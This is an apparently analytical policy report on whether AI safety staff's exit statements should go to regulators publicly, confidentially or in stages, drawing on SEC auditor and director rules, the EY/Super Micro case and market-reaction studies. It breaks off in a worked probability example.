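# Public or confidential: where departing AI safety staff's statements to regulators should go

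## What an exit statement is and where it can be sent

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, employ safety staff to assess, reduce or oversee the risks of those models. These staff test models before release, monitor how they behave in use and write assessments for the managers who decide whether to launch them. When one of them resigns, it is usually hard for outsiders to tell whether they left for a personal reason, such as a better salary or a move to another city, or because they believed the company was about to do something dangerous.

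An exit statement is a departing employee's own account, given to an authority, of why they left and whether they have any safety concerns. A law could require these statements or only invite them. Either way, its drafters have to decide who can read them.

Suppose a researcher resigns a week before a launch. She believes her managers cut short a test of whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon, although the company's published safety policy promised the full test. Her statement makes that accusation and includes the partial test results, the prompts that got past the model's safeguards, and the names of two colleagues who objected with her. Customers and legislators have good reason to want the accusation, but almost nobody should see the prompts, and the colleagues never agreed to be named. A public register would release all of it unless someone edited it first. If the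 statement goes to a regulator bound to secrecy, the public learns nothing from it before the launch, and perhaps nothing afterward.

Lawmakers in other fields have settled the same question differently. When a listed US company changes its auditor, the auditor's letter goes on the public file at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Notices to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises British financial firms, stay with the regulator. EU whistleblower law lets a person go to an authority first and to the public later.

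### How it differs from a post, a report and a notice

People who leave AI companies over safety already say so publicly, mostly on social media. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in a post on X in September 2026. Seven months earlier, Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) had counted at least four senior departures of this kind from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within a week, one announced in a *New York Times* op-ed and another in a two-page letter with footnotes. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote that letter. He warned of a world in peril but, as Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* pointed out, did not specify why he was leaving. People who post publicly choose the timing, audience and subject,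 and can leave out what a regulator would ask about first. Staff who dislike publicity may write nothing.

Contracts also limit what a post can contain. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) recounts that in 2024 OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign very broad promises not to criticise the company or lose equity they had already earned. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms. But Kokotajlo was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining, as he explained in remarks reprinted by AIWI, an organisation that helps AI insiders find legal counsel. A statement to an authority can disclose more than a post wherever a law overrides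 such terms.

A whistleblower report from someone still employed is a closer relative. What separates the two is the trigger. An employee blows the whistle after concluding that something is wrong, and the law often sets a high bar for that conclusion. Under the California Legislature's *CA SB53*, a 2025 statute usually called SB 53, a safety employee who reports a danger needs reasonable cause to believe that it is specific and substantial and that it results from a "catastrophic risk". That means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. (Reports that the developer has broken the statute itself do not have to clear that threshold.)

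Everyone who leaves files an exit statement, whatever they believe, so the statement may report a worry well short of catastrophe or no worry at all. A leaver with no worries files a nil statement, a required declaration that they have nothing to bring to the reader's attention. If ten people leave a safety team in a year and nobody calls the whistleblower hotline, a regulator cannot tell whether they were contented or frightened. Ten nil statements would be somewhat better evidence that they were contented, though far from proof, since a frightened person can sign a false one.

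The employer's own notice that someone has left is a separate document, in which the company gives its reason for the departure. That reason can conflict with the departing person's account. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch describe. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and gave another reason, which she denies. A regulator that received only the company's notice would have only the company's side of that dispute. The case is also a reason for a rule to cover people the company dismisses as well as those who resign.

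An exit-statement duty would still require employers to give the regulator a list of leavers, because without that list the regulator cannot know whose statement is missing. Leavers therefore cannot be anonymous to the regulator, even where the public never learns their names.

### The four routes

The table lists where a statement could be sent. In staged reporting, a confidential notice comes first, and publication may follow if a stated condition is met. In a published summary, the regulator describes many statements together and leaves out names and other identifying details.

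| Route | Who reads it | When | Who can answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public filing | Anyone | At once or within days | The developer, former colleagues and outside experts, in public |
| Confidential notice | The regulator only | On receipt | The developer, if the regulator puts the concern to it |
| Staged reporting | The regulator, then possibly the press and the public | On receipt, then after a set time or event | The developer, through the regulator at first; anyone after publication |
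| Published summary | The regulator reads the original, the public a version without names | On receipt; the summary perhaps once a year | The developer, but only in general terms, since readers cannot recognise the case |

The last column is easy to overlook, but a leaver can be wrong, or can have seen only part of a decision, and somebody has to be able to say so. A public filing allows an open reply, but it draws the leaver into a public argument with a former employer, and its readers cannot make either side produce documents. A regulator may be able to demand documents and can go back to the leaver with questions, but outsiders have to trust that it has done so.

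Staged reporting comes in two versions, which differ in how the statement becomes public. Under EU whistleblower law, the departing staff member can decide to go public after the authority has failed to act. Under a publication timer, the statement comes out automatically after a set time unless a stated condition prevents it.

Routes can also be combined, and California already pairs limited access with a summary for safety employees' voluntary reports. The Legislature exempted those reports from the state's public records law and required the Attorney General to produce an anonymised, aggregated summary of them for the Legislature and the Governor every year from 1 January 2027. The exemption is weaker than a duty of secrecy, though, and the Attorney General may pass the reports themselves to other parts of government.

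### Who could receive a statement today

Several public bodies could receive a safety concern from someone leaving a developer, but none is responsible for collecting exit statements.

- **The EU AI Office** has enforced the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), and it runs a European Commission inbox for people with a professional connection to a provider.
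- **California's Attorney General** can receive reports of catastrophic risk from safety employees, and reports of violations from any employee.
- **California's Office of Emergency Services** collects incident reports from developers and also from members of the public, a group that would include former staff.
- **US federal authorities** count as protected recipients under SB 53, but the statute names none, and Tech Policy Press found it unclear whether a member of Congress would qualify.
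- **The UK's AI Security Institute** tests models for the government and has no regulator's role; alumni of OpenAI and Google work there, as The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported, so it could at least follow a technical statement.
- **The FCA** has long experience of confidential notices, but its remit is finance.

The federal option is the weakest because, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. A departing employee might be protected when reporting to a federal official who has no power over the matter. British whistleblowing law favours reports to bodies on an official list, so anyone drafting a rule that sends statements to the AI Security Institute should check that the institute is on the list.

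No jurisdiction appears to have adopted an exit-statement duty by December 2026. SB 53 forbids developers to stop safety employees from speaking to the authorities, but does not require those employees to speak. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In the EU, reporting to the AI Office's inbox is voluntary. *Frontier AI safety regulations*, Kodama and Chen's (2026) guide for laboratory staff, explains that developers that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise not to retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks. That promise does not require departing employees to make a statement.

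Washington has so far relied on commitments from the companies. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) described the September 2026 accord as a continuation of self-regulation. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that the signatories are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Those auditors might well want to hear from departing staff, but the developers will be paying them, and a statement to them would not be a statement to an authority.

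Congress has stronger proposals before it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, with a system for evaluating advanced models and the power to block dangerous ones. The comparison covers licensing, government evaluators inside companies and liability for harm, but does not mention statements from departing staff. If one of the bills passed, it would create the missing federal recipient for these statements.

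A drafter who started from California's SB 53 would inherit its vague definition of a "covered employee", which is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI argues that this could mean a handful of people on a safety team or, if information security staff count, a large share of the company. Employees are unsure whether the law protects them if they choose to report, and if reporting became mandatory, they would be unsure whether staying silent was illegal.

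The definition also doesn't mention former staff, so the provision may no longer protect someone who writes to the Attorney General even a day after leaving. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a pending federal bill, would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, according to *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* (Luskin, 2025). A state rule could borrow that wording or make the statement due before the last day of work.

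AI has no exit-statement duty to study, so most of the evidence on the routes has to come from finance and general whistleblower law. The comparison helps show how readers, employers and regulators respond to a statement. It is a weaker guide to the risks for the person making the statement and the risks of disclosing its content. A safety researcher is one person, often hoping to work for another of a small number of employers, while an audit firm that loses a client has other clients. The researcher's statement may also contain information that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, unlike an audit firm's opinion of the accounts.

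### Four tests, and why they conflict

This report compares the routes using four tests. The first is whether the statement gives readers new information they could use. Audience size is only part of this test, because a statement can reach millions of people and still be too vague to use.

The second test is what secrets the route exposes. California law lets developers redact their published safety documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, and that list is a fair starting point for exit statements too. Some of these concerns are much more serious than others, since a leaked way around a model's safeguards could hurt the public, while a leaked training method costs the company money.

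The third test is what the leaver risks. The most obvious risks are losing equity and being sued, followed by trouble finding the next job. For some people, the attention itself is a risk. Kokotajlo, who was willing to give up a fortune to speak, also admitted to being "a bit scared of media attention" in remarks that AIWI reprinted.

The last test is whether someone with the power to change what the developer does receives the statement, understands it and acts on it. The Institute for Law & AI observes that California's Attorney General, for example, has no clear mandate to intervene over a catastrophic risk when the developer has broken no law.

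A route that does well on one test can do badly on another because people write differently for different readers. The researcher in the invented case knows that her former employer's lawyers will read a public filing, so she leaves out the prompts and her colleagues' names. Those omissions are reasonable, but she probably also leaves out the partial test results and softens the accusation until it is safe to sign. A large audience then receives a document with little in it. If she writes to a regulator in confidence, she can include everything, but the statement's value then depends on the fourth test. If the regulator lacks the power or expertise to respond, nobody can use the fullest account of the problem.

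A published summary lowers the risk to a departing employee only if it could also describe other people, and in frontier AI there are few others it could describe. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI counted two companies publicly known to exceed SB 53's computing threshold, one of which also exceeded its revenue threshold. The count may have grown, but "a safety employee at a large developer" would still describe a small group, and colleagues could often identify the person. The regulator can remove more detail to prevent that, but readers then learn less.

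Staged reporting partly avoids these conflicts, but it takes time. The AI Office aims to give whistleblowers feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The researcher, however, was concerned about a launch one week away.

The tests do not always conflict. A leaver who feels safe writes more, which helps the reader, and a regulator can act more easily on a detailed statement. How far the tests conflict depends on the concern as well as the route. An allegation that a company broke its published policy can often be published in full without harming anyone outside the company, but a working method for getting weapons advice out of a model cannot, and the researcher's statement contains both.

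## How public filing works when an auditor or director leaves

US securities law already has a working system for public exit statements, designed for auditors. An auditor is an outside accounting firm that checks a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether investors can rely on them. When an auditor leaves, investors may not know whether it lost the job over its fees or found a problem in the accounts. Outsiders face much the same uncertainty when people leave an AI safety team. The SEC requires the company to report the auditor's departure, then publishes the auditor's reply alongside the company's report.

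### The procedure, day by day

When an audit firm resigns, the company must report it under Item 4.01 of the SEC's *Form 8-K*, which listed companies use to announce important events between their regular reports. The report is due within four business days, so if the firm resigns on a Monday in a week without public holidays, the company must file by Friday. Under SEC staff guidance (2017), a company that is about to publish its annual report cannot disclose the resignation there instead.

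Item 304 of Regulation S-K, a set of SEC disclosure rules that several forms share, specifies what the filing must contain. The company must state whether the auditor resigned, declined reappointment or was dismissed, and on what date. Cooley's *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure*, a law firm's checklist, advises against vaguer wording such as "parted ways". Perkins Coie's *Auditors* (2023), another law firm's guide, lists the other required disclosures: any adverse or qualified opinion the auditor gave in the past two fiscal years, whether the board or its audit committee approved the change, and any disagreements with the auditor.

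A disagreement here means a dispute over accounting principles, disclosure or the scope of the audit. It counts even if the company settled it to the auditor's satisfaction, as long as it was serious enough that the auditor would otherwise have mentioned it in the audit report.

The look-back period covers the two most recent fiscal years and, as SEC staff explain in their answers on Item 304, the time from the end of the second year to the day the auditor left. For a company whose fiscal year is the calendar year and whose auditor left on 1 October 2026, the period would start on 1 January 2024.

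The company must also disclose "reportable events". These are mostly warnings that the auditor gave, whether or not anyone argued with them, and Perkins Coie describes four kinds:

- The company lacks the internal controls it needs to produce reliable accounts.
- The auditor can no longer rely on what managers tell it, or is unwilling to be associated with the accounts they prepare.
- The audit needs to become significantly wider.
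- New information undermines an earlier audit report, and nobody has resolved the problem.

SEC staff apply the first of these strictly, so a company must disclose the warning even if it repaired its controls before the auditor left. A "material weakness" counts as a reportable event, but a less serious "significant deficiency" does not by itself. A material weakness means there is a reasonable possibility that the controls will miss a material error in the accounts.

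By the day it files its report, the company must give the auditor a copy and ask for a letter to the SEC stating whether the auditor agrees with the report. If the letter is ready, the company attaches it as an exhibit. Otherwise, according to Perkins Coie, the company files the letter as an amendment within two days of receiving it and no later than ten business days after the original report. Anyone can read both documents for free on the SEC's website.

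### What the company can leave out

When an auditor leaves, the company writes the account of the departure and the auditor responds in a letter. This works well because the company, which has the most to hide, must commit to a written account knowing that the auditor, who is best placed to contradict it, will read it the same day. It also takes the auditor little effort, since one sentence is enough to agree. But the company chooses the framing, and the auditor's letter only has to address what the company wrote.

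Item 304 also does not require a general reason for leaving. An auditor might resign because it has grown uneasy about a client, without yet disagreeing over the accounts or giving one of the listed warnings. The public file will then show a resignation, a date and probably an explicit statement that there were no disagreements, since a company with none to report must say so. A company with no reportable events can leave them out, so a reader who finds none mentioned has to trust that there were none. A drafter borrowing from Item 304 would do better to require an explicit "none" for both disagreements and reportable events.

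The duty to produce a letter falls on the company, which has to ask for one. An auditor who declines leaves a visible gap, because SEC staff expect the company to disclose the refusal, but readers do not learn the reason for it. (Auditors also have a confidential route to the SEC for suspected illegal acts, which belongs with the other confidential notices.)

A related Form 8-K rule applies even if nobody leaves. If an auditor tells a company that investors should stop relying on an earlier audit report, Item 4.02(b) requires the company to disclose the warning within four business days, and the company must again request and file the auditor's letter. The AI equivalent would be a current safety lead telling a developer that its published risk assessment no longer holds.

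### A director who resigns over a disagreement

A director is a closer model for a safety researcher than an auditor is, because a director is one person. Item 5.02(a) applies when a director resigns, or refuses to stand for re-election, over a disagreement about the company's "operations, policies or practices". It also applies when the company removes a director for cause.

SEC staff read the category of disagreements about operations, policies or practices broadly, and it covers far more than accounting. They cite a 2007 case against Hewlett-Packard, which involved a dispute over how the chairman and other board members had dealt with a director's alleged unauthorised disclosures. The staff treat an objection to that process as such a disagreement. By the same reading, a dispute over how managers handled an internal safety complaint would count, even if nobody disputed the complaint itself.

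When a director leaves over a disagreement, the company does have to give a reason. Within four business days, it must file a brief description of the disagreement that it believes led to the departure, along with the date and the director's committee seats. It must give the director a copy by the day of filing and a chance to send a letter agreeing or disagreeing. The director should write "as promptly as possible" but has no fixed deadline. The company must publish any such letter within two business days of receiving it.

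If the director has written to the company about the circumstances of the resignation, the company must file that correspondence too. The same requirement would be hazardous in AI. In the invented case, the researcher's resignation email would become a public exhibit, including the prompts and her colleagues' names.

Directors can also easily avoid giving a reason. Item 5.02(a) covers a resignation over a disagreement only if an executive officer knows about the disagreement. If a director keeps quiet about it and cites family commitments, the resignation falls under Item 5.02(b), which requires the company to disclose only the fact and date of the departure. The same applies when a chief executive or finance chief resigns, even in protest.

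### Ernst & Young and Super Micro

Ernst & Young (EY), one of the largest accounting firms in the world, resigned as auditor of Super Micro Computer on Thursday 24 October 2024. Super Micro, a Californian company that makes servers for AI, disclosed the resignation in a Form 8-K on Wednesday 30 October, the last day allowed. People who bought its shares during the three full trading days in between did not know that its auditor had quit.

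EY had been Super Micro's auditor since March 2023 but had not issued an audit report, according to a summary of the filing on Moomoo, a trading platform. In late July 2024, according to the company's description quoted in TipRanks' *Supermicro plunges after Ernst & Young resigns as registered public accountant*, EY raised concerns with the audit committee about governance, transparency and internal controls, and warned that the annual report might be late. In response, the board appointed a special committee to investigate. Item 4.01 did not require Super Micro to publish any of this in July, because EY had not yet resigned.

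ABC News' *Super Micro Computer's shares plunge 33% after server maker's accounting firm quits* reported that information from that review led EY to question whether the company "demonstrates a commitment to integrity and ethical values", and whether there was oversight independent of the chief executive. Intelligize's *Split with EY the Latest Bad News for Super Micro* quotes EY's resignation letter, in which EY wrote that it could no longer rely on what management and the audit committee told it, and that it was "unwilling to be associated with" the accounts management had prepared.

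EY's letter closely follows the rule's wording for one reportable event, in which an auditor can no longer trust what managers tell it. That let EY send a precise signal to anyone who knew the rule, without revealing what it had found. EY also went beyond the standard wording by including the audit committee, the directors whose job is to help an auditor stand up to management.

The shares fell 33% that day. One case cannot show how investors usually react (the share-price studies address that), and Super Micro already had problems. A short seller, an investor who profits when a share price falls, had accused it of "glaring accounting red flags". Capital Brief noted that the company had also paid $17.5 million in 2020 to settle an SEC investigation of its accounting, without admitting or denying the allegations.

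In the same filing, Super Micro said that it disagreed with EY's decision, that the special committee had not finished, and that it did not expect to restate its quarterly reports for fiscal 2024 or its accounts for earlier years. EY agreed with only certain parts of the filing, according to LongPort, a brokerage platform. That does not necessarily mean EY thought the rest was false, because an auditor cannot vouch for a former client's expectations.

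BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that by 13 November the special committee had finished investigating EY's initial concerns but still had other work to do. On 2 December, Super Micro announced that the committee had found no evidence of misconduct by management or the board, and had concluded that the facts it examined did not support what EY had written. However, the company's own board had appointed the committee, and outsiders could not inspect the evidence.

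Both Super Micro and its former auditor, EY, could claim some support from the overdue annual report the company filed in February 2025. The new auditor, BDO, accepted the accounts, but the report disclosed material weaknesses in internal controls, which EY had complained about in July 2024.

Later events have not settled the argument. Law360's *Super Micro Fraud Suit Dismissed Over Vague Allegations* reports that a federal judge has dismissed, for now, a shareholder suit over the company's accounting because the allegations were too vague. In 2026 Super Micro fired several employees after an investigation into the smuggling of $2.5 billion of AI chips to China, but maintained that senior managers had known nothing (Tom's Hardware, *Supermicro fires several employees following investigation*). The shares fell again in November on reports of a federal smuggling probe (Moadel 2026, *Super Micro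 Falls 5% as Reported DOJ Smuggling Probe Weighs*).

Nothing public connects the smuggling affair to EY's statement, so the affair doesn't prove that EY was right. EY wrote about integrity in such general terms that almost any later scandal will seem to confirm what it said. A researcher who wrote only that she had lost faith in her managers' commitment to safety would create the same difficulty for her readers.

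### Whether the rules reach an AI safety researcher

Form 8-K applies only to companies that report to the SEC, broadly those with publicly traded securities. Among AI developers, these include Alphabet (which owns Google DeepMind), Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI and Anthropic began as private companies, and the form applies to a private company only once it takes on SEC reporting duties, usually by going public. Anyone relying on the rule should check a developer's status on the relevant date.

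Even at a listed company, a safety researcher is neither the auditor nor a director. Item 5.02(b) also covers a short list of top posts and the "named executive officers", the executives whose pay the company's latest pay disclosure had to cover. A head of safety would normally have to be among the best-paid executives to count as one. That group may shrink, because the SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), proposed in November, would focus pay disclosure on the chief executive and the finance chief.

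The disclosure rules also leave a gap for subsidiaries. SEC staff apply most Form 8-K items to a company's subsidiaries as well as to the parent, but they apply Item 5.02, which covers changes of directors and principal officers, only to the parent. If the head of Google DeepMind resigned in protest, Item 5.02 would not require Alphabet to report it unless that person also held one of the listed posts at Alphabet itself. Item 8.01 lets a company volunteer news that it considers important to shareholders, but few companies seem likely to volunteer news of such a resignation.

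### Translating the procedure for a safety researcher

A legislature would therefore have to write a new rule. The SEC's steps would work roughly as follows for the researcher who resigns a week before a launch.

1. On Monday she tells her manager that she is leaving. Spoken notice starts the clock, as it does for a director, so the developer cannot gain time by waiting for a letter.
2. By Friday the developer files a public notice with the date of her resignation and any disagreement or listed warning from the look-back period. If there were none, it has to declare that.
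3. The developer gives her a copy the same day and asks whether she agrees.
4. She has ten business days to reply, and the developer publishes her reply within two days of receiving it. If she refuses to reply, the developer discloses the refusal.

The auditor's list of warnings also fits AI safety staff well. A departing employee might have told managers that the company lacked the means to run a test properly, that she could not rely on the results they gave her, that testing needed to be much broader, or that new results undermined a published safety assessment. A developer could report any of these warnings in a sentence without disclosing any prompts.

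The deadlines are too slow for an AI launch. If the launch goes ahead on the following Monday, her reply could arrive eleven days after it. The two-year look-back also suits annual accounts better than AI models, which developers replace within months, so a drafter might limit it to models still in use or about to launch. Neither Item 4.01 nor Item 5.02 has a provision for withholding dangerous information, though Form 8-K lets a company postpone its report of a cybersecurity incident when the US Attorney General finds that publishing it would put the public or the country's security at substantial risk.

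A harder problem is deciding which disagreements count. An auditor gives an opinion on the accounts, and a disagreement counts if it would have changed the audit report. A safety researcher often signs nothing that outsiders read. Without a similar boundary, a developer would have to report every argument on a research team or decide for itself which ones were important. The best substitute is probably to count disagreements over whether the developer followed its published safety policy. That would include a dispute over the shortened biological-weapons test but exclude a complaint that the policy itself was too weak, which may be more serious.

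Auditors also have professional standards to cite. EY could write that it could no longer do the work "in accordance with applicable law or professional obligations", which presents resignation as almost a duty. Terms like "material weakness" have definitions, so investors have some idea how worried to be. Safety researchers have no licensing body to tell them when to refuse to sign, and what one researcher calls "inadequate testing" another may consider an ordinary compromise. If they filed publicly, readers would also have more notices to interpret. A company has one principal auditor, who sees the accounts as a whole, while a developer can lose many safety staff in a year, each of whom saw part of the work.

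The SEC's design depends on the departing auditor or director being willing to contradict the company in public. An audit firm can usually take that risk because it has other clients and its own lawyers, but a researcher looking for her next job often can't. Her easiest option is to agree with the developer's notice, even if it is badly wrong. Directors also act as individuals, but many have a main career elsewhere, so the rule for them doesn't solve this problem.

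An auditor's resignation also hinders the company. *Super Micro just hired a new auditor* (Gerut, 2024) reported that Super Micro could not produce audited accounts without a replacement, and that its Nasdaq listing was at risk until it found one. The company had to satisfy a second firm that could read why the first had left. A developer that loses a safety researcher can still launch on schedule. To get a similar effect, a legislature would have to require someone else to complete and sign the unfinished test before the launch, which is a much bigger demand than disclosure.

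## What investors and the public learn from a published statement

Super Micro's shares fell by a third on the day investors learned that EY had resigned, but few departures move a share price that much. To estimate the typical effect, accounting researchers average the abnormal return across many departures. The abnormal return is the part of a share price change that market movements don't explain. If the market's rise would normally lift a company's shares by 1%, and they fall by 2% instead, the abnormal return is −3%. Unrelated news about individual companies mostly cancels out in the average, so what remains should mostly reflect the announcement.

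### The reason or the departure

Whisenant, Sankaraguruswamy and Raghunandan (2003), in *Market reactions to disclosure of reportable events*, examined 1,264 auditor changes at US companies between 1993 and 1996. In 118 of them, the company disclosed a reportable event, such as weak internal controls or managers whose statements the auditor could not rely on. Those companies had an average abnormal return of −2.75% over the three days around the filing and −5.53% over seven days. The result held when the researchers controlled for resignations and disagreements, so investors do seem to have responded to the warnings themselves.

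Investors reacted more strongly to warnings about reliability than to warnings about weak controls. That seems sensible, since weak controls could let errors through, while managers who can't be trusted may already have done so. If safety statements work the same way, a researcher who writes that she could not rely on the test results will tell readers more than one who writes that her team was short of staff.

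*Do auditor resignations reduce uncertainty about the quality of firms' financial reporting?* (Beneish, Hopkins and colleagues, 2005) looked only at resignations, 109 of them from 1994 to 1998. In about a quarter, someone disclosed a disagreement over accounting or internal controls, and the client's share price fell. In the rest, nobody disclosed such a disagreement, and the study found no effect on the share price. On this evidence, investors learned nothing about a company from its auditor's resignation alone.

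When an auditor dropped a client, shares rose at similar, poorly performing companies that it kept, apparently because investors assumed it had reviewed all its risky clients and judged these ones acceptable. AI has no close equivalent, because a safety researcher normally works for one developer at a time.

British evidence points the other way. UK company law requires a resigning auditor to warn shareholders and creditors of anything they ought to know, which makes it the closest of these regimes to an exit-statement duty. *The market reaction to auditor resignations* (Dunn, Hillier and Marshall, 1999) found that very few auditors reported a problem, yet share prices fell on the date of the resignation letter. The size of the reaction was related to the size of the audit firm. Giving up a listed client is expensive, so investors may have treated the resignation as a bad sign whatever the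 letter contained. This is discouraging for anyone designing a nil statement, because the absence of a warning did not stop the shares from falling.

An experiment gave a similar result. In *Does information about auditor switches affect investing decisions?*, Schneider (2015) asked participants to rate a company's risk and then divide $10,000 between its shares and a money market account. The questionnaire had five versions, which differed in whether the company had changed auditors and why. Participants rated the company as riskier if it had changed auditors, and invested marginally less in it. It made no significant difference whether the auditor had resigned or been dismissed, or whether a disagreement was stated.

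### Why the results differ

Part of the explanation is probably who the readers were. A share price reflects the decisions of traders, many of them professionals who know that "disagreement" has a precise meaning in an SEC filing. Someone filling in a questionnaire may take it to mean an ordinary quarrel. Most members of the public would read a safety researcher's statement more like Schneider's participants than like professional investors, unless the form explained its terms.

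The measuring period also matters. *How do investors react to auditor resignations?* (Choi, Mande and Son, 2019) found that shares started to fall 60 days before a resignation was announced and kept falling for at least 30 days afterward. A study that measures only the few days around the announcement will miss most of that decline. The announcement itself can't explain the fall that came before it. Either the news leaked or, more likely in many cases, the company was already in trouble and the auditor left for that reason.

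Choi and colleagues also found that investors reacted to reportable events in the years after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law that tightened US rules on company accounts. They suggest that investors had stopped treating every resignation as bad news and begun to read the reasons. That can't be the full explanation, because Whisenant and colleagues had already found a reaction in the 1990s. Small samples may account for some of the remaining differences. A quarter of 109 resignations is only about 27 companies, and the study could easily have missed a modest effect among the other 82.

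### What companies keep back

Investors can only react to the reasons they are given. In *Voluntary disclosure of reasons for auditor changes and the capital market reaction*, Hossain, Mitra and Rezaee (2014) found that managers were more likely to explain an auditor change when the reason was harmless, and less likely when there had been warning signs. Investors reacted badly to changes with warning signs, even after the researchers controlled for reportable events. An AI developer free to choose which departures to explain would presumably give the reason when a safety researcher left to start a family, but not when one left over a cancelled test.

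A disclosure duty does not necessarily solve this problem. Jeffrey Burks and Jennifer Stevens studied about 1,400 cases in which US companies dismissed their auditors. According to Roddel (2021), in *Disclosures on auditor firings are useless in forecasting restatement trouble, study shows*, the required disclosures did not help predict restatements, in which a company corrects its published accounts. They did not improve predictions of delisting either, according to the study's abstract, reprinted in Marsh's *Burks Paper Accepted by JAPP*.

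The date of the dismissal was more useful. Companies usually engage an auditor early in the fiscal year, so a company that dismisses its auditor later in the year has changed its mind within months. Companies that dismissed their auditor in the second half of the year, or during the audit work after it ended, were roughly 40% more likely to issue a restatement. If 10 in 100 companies with early dismissals restated, about 14 in 100 with late dismissals would. Yet the companies with late dismissals were no more likely to disclose a dispute.

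This finding and the price falls that Whisenant and colleagues measured can both be right, though they seem to conflict. Investors may value a company less after it discloses a warning while many companies with equally serious problems disclose nothing, in which case the warnings will be a poor guide to which companies have serious problems. Investors may also worry about things other than a restatement, such as lawsuits or the cost of a new auditor. The newer study covers only dismissals, which companies report far more often than resignations and which are harder to interpret.

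Burks suggested that the SEC should ask companies about dismissals directly. The SEC did so at least once, in 2010, when it asked Blue Wave Group why it had dismissed its auditor. The company replied with specific complaints, including that its main contact at the audit firm was still a student. AI developers might also give specific answers to direct questions, and a regulator that can ask follow-up questions will probably learn more than it would from a form. Even if the statements are bland, comparing the dates when people leave a safety team with launch dates could be informative.

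### When directors leave

The research on directors is closer to a safety researcher's case because it concerns individuals with careers to protect. Bar-Hava, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Do independent directors tell the truth, the whole truth*, studied independent directors, who sit on a company's board without being part of its management. Directors were more likely to resign if they had strong reputations and if the company was about to do badly. Those who resigned tended to give harmless reasons that nobody could check. Suspicious investors pushed the share price down, but not far enough, judging by the companies' later performance.

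The departures themselves were a better guide than the explanations. *The dark side of outside directors*, by Rüdiger Fahlenbrach, Angie Low and René Stulz, found that after a director left unexpectedly, companies had weaker share performance and operating results and were more likely to restate earnings or face a securities fraud suit. Business Ethics (2010) reported that the sample covered 10,513 companies and 64,105 directors between 1989 and 2004. The researchers think directors leave early partly to protect their reputations. A safety researcher who expects a scandal has the same motive to leave quietly before it breaks.

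*Upheaval in the Boardroom* (Dewally and Peck, 2010) compared 52 outside directors whose resignations were reported in the financial press between 1990 and 2003 with 52 who left without an announcement. About half of the public group said they were too busy. The other half left over a conflict or a problem at the company, and those companies tended to have weak boards, falling sales and signs that managers had inflated earnings. In the six months after the announcements, the companies that directors had criticised replaced managers more often and their shares beat the market.

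Dewally and Peck conclude that public criticism pushed boards to act. They may be right, but struggling companies often recover somewhat anyway, and about 26 cases is a small sample. Investors also had reason to believe these directors, who were insiders and in many cases finance professionals who had sat on audit or pay committees. A junior member of a safety team would have less standing with investors, even if her evidence were strong.

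Some evidence also suggests that a legal duty to disclose makes disputes public. Dewally and Peck cite Agrawal and Chen's sample of 168 director resignations, drawn from SEC filings made between 1995 and 2006. More than 42% of the resignations fell in 2005 and 2006, after the SEC had begun requiring companies to disclose a disagreement. The size and timing of the jump suggest that earlier disputes had stayed private, although directors may also have quarrelled more in those years, which followed several large accounting scandals.

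### What a price move can prove

A fall in the share price is good evidence that investors learned something new and expected it to cost the company money. It is much weaker evidence that the statement was true, since investors can overreact or believe a mistaken auditor. If the price doesn't move, investors may just have heard the news already.

The bigger difficulty for AI is that shareholders and the public have different things to lose. If a model helps someone make a biological weapon, most of the victims will own no shares in the developer, and the shareholders can lose no more than they invested. Investors might even welcome a statement that managers cut a safety test short, if they think the product will reach customers sooner. At a company the size of Alphabet, a dispute over one model might not move its share price.

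Some developers have had no public share price. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were each preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). The price studies are therefore best used as evidence of how people interpret statements. They show that informed readers can learn something from a short formal statement, particularly if it gives a specific reason, but often have to guess when it does not.

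### What an objection or a silence is worth

An example with invented figures shows how much a reader should change their mind. Suppose 10% of developers are hiding a serious safety failure. When a safety employee leaves one of these developers, there is a 40% chance they object in their exit statement. At the other developers the chance is 5%, because people can be mistaken or object to something minor.

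Suppose 1,000 developers each have one leaver, and 100 of the developers are hiding a failure. Leavers object at 40 of those 100 developers and at 45 of the other 900. If a leaver objects, the chance that the developer is hiding a failure is therefore 40/85, or about 47%. The other 915 leavers say nothing, and 60 of them worked for a developer that is hiding a failure, so the chance after a silence is 60/915, or about 7%.

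Now suppose the statements are public and many departing staff fear the attention. The chance of an objection drops to 15% if there is a hidden failure and to 2% if there is not.

| | Leavers write freely | Leavers fear publicity |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden failures that a leaver flags, out of 100 | 40 | 15 |
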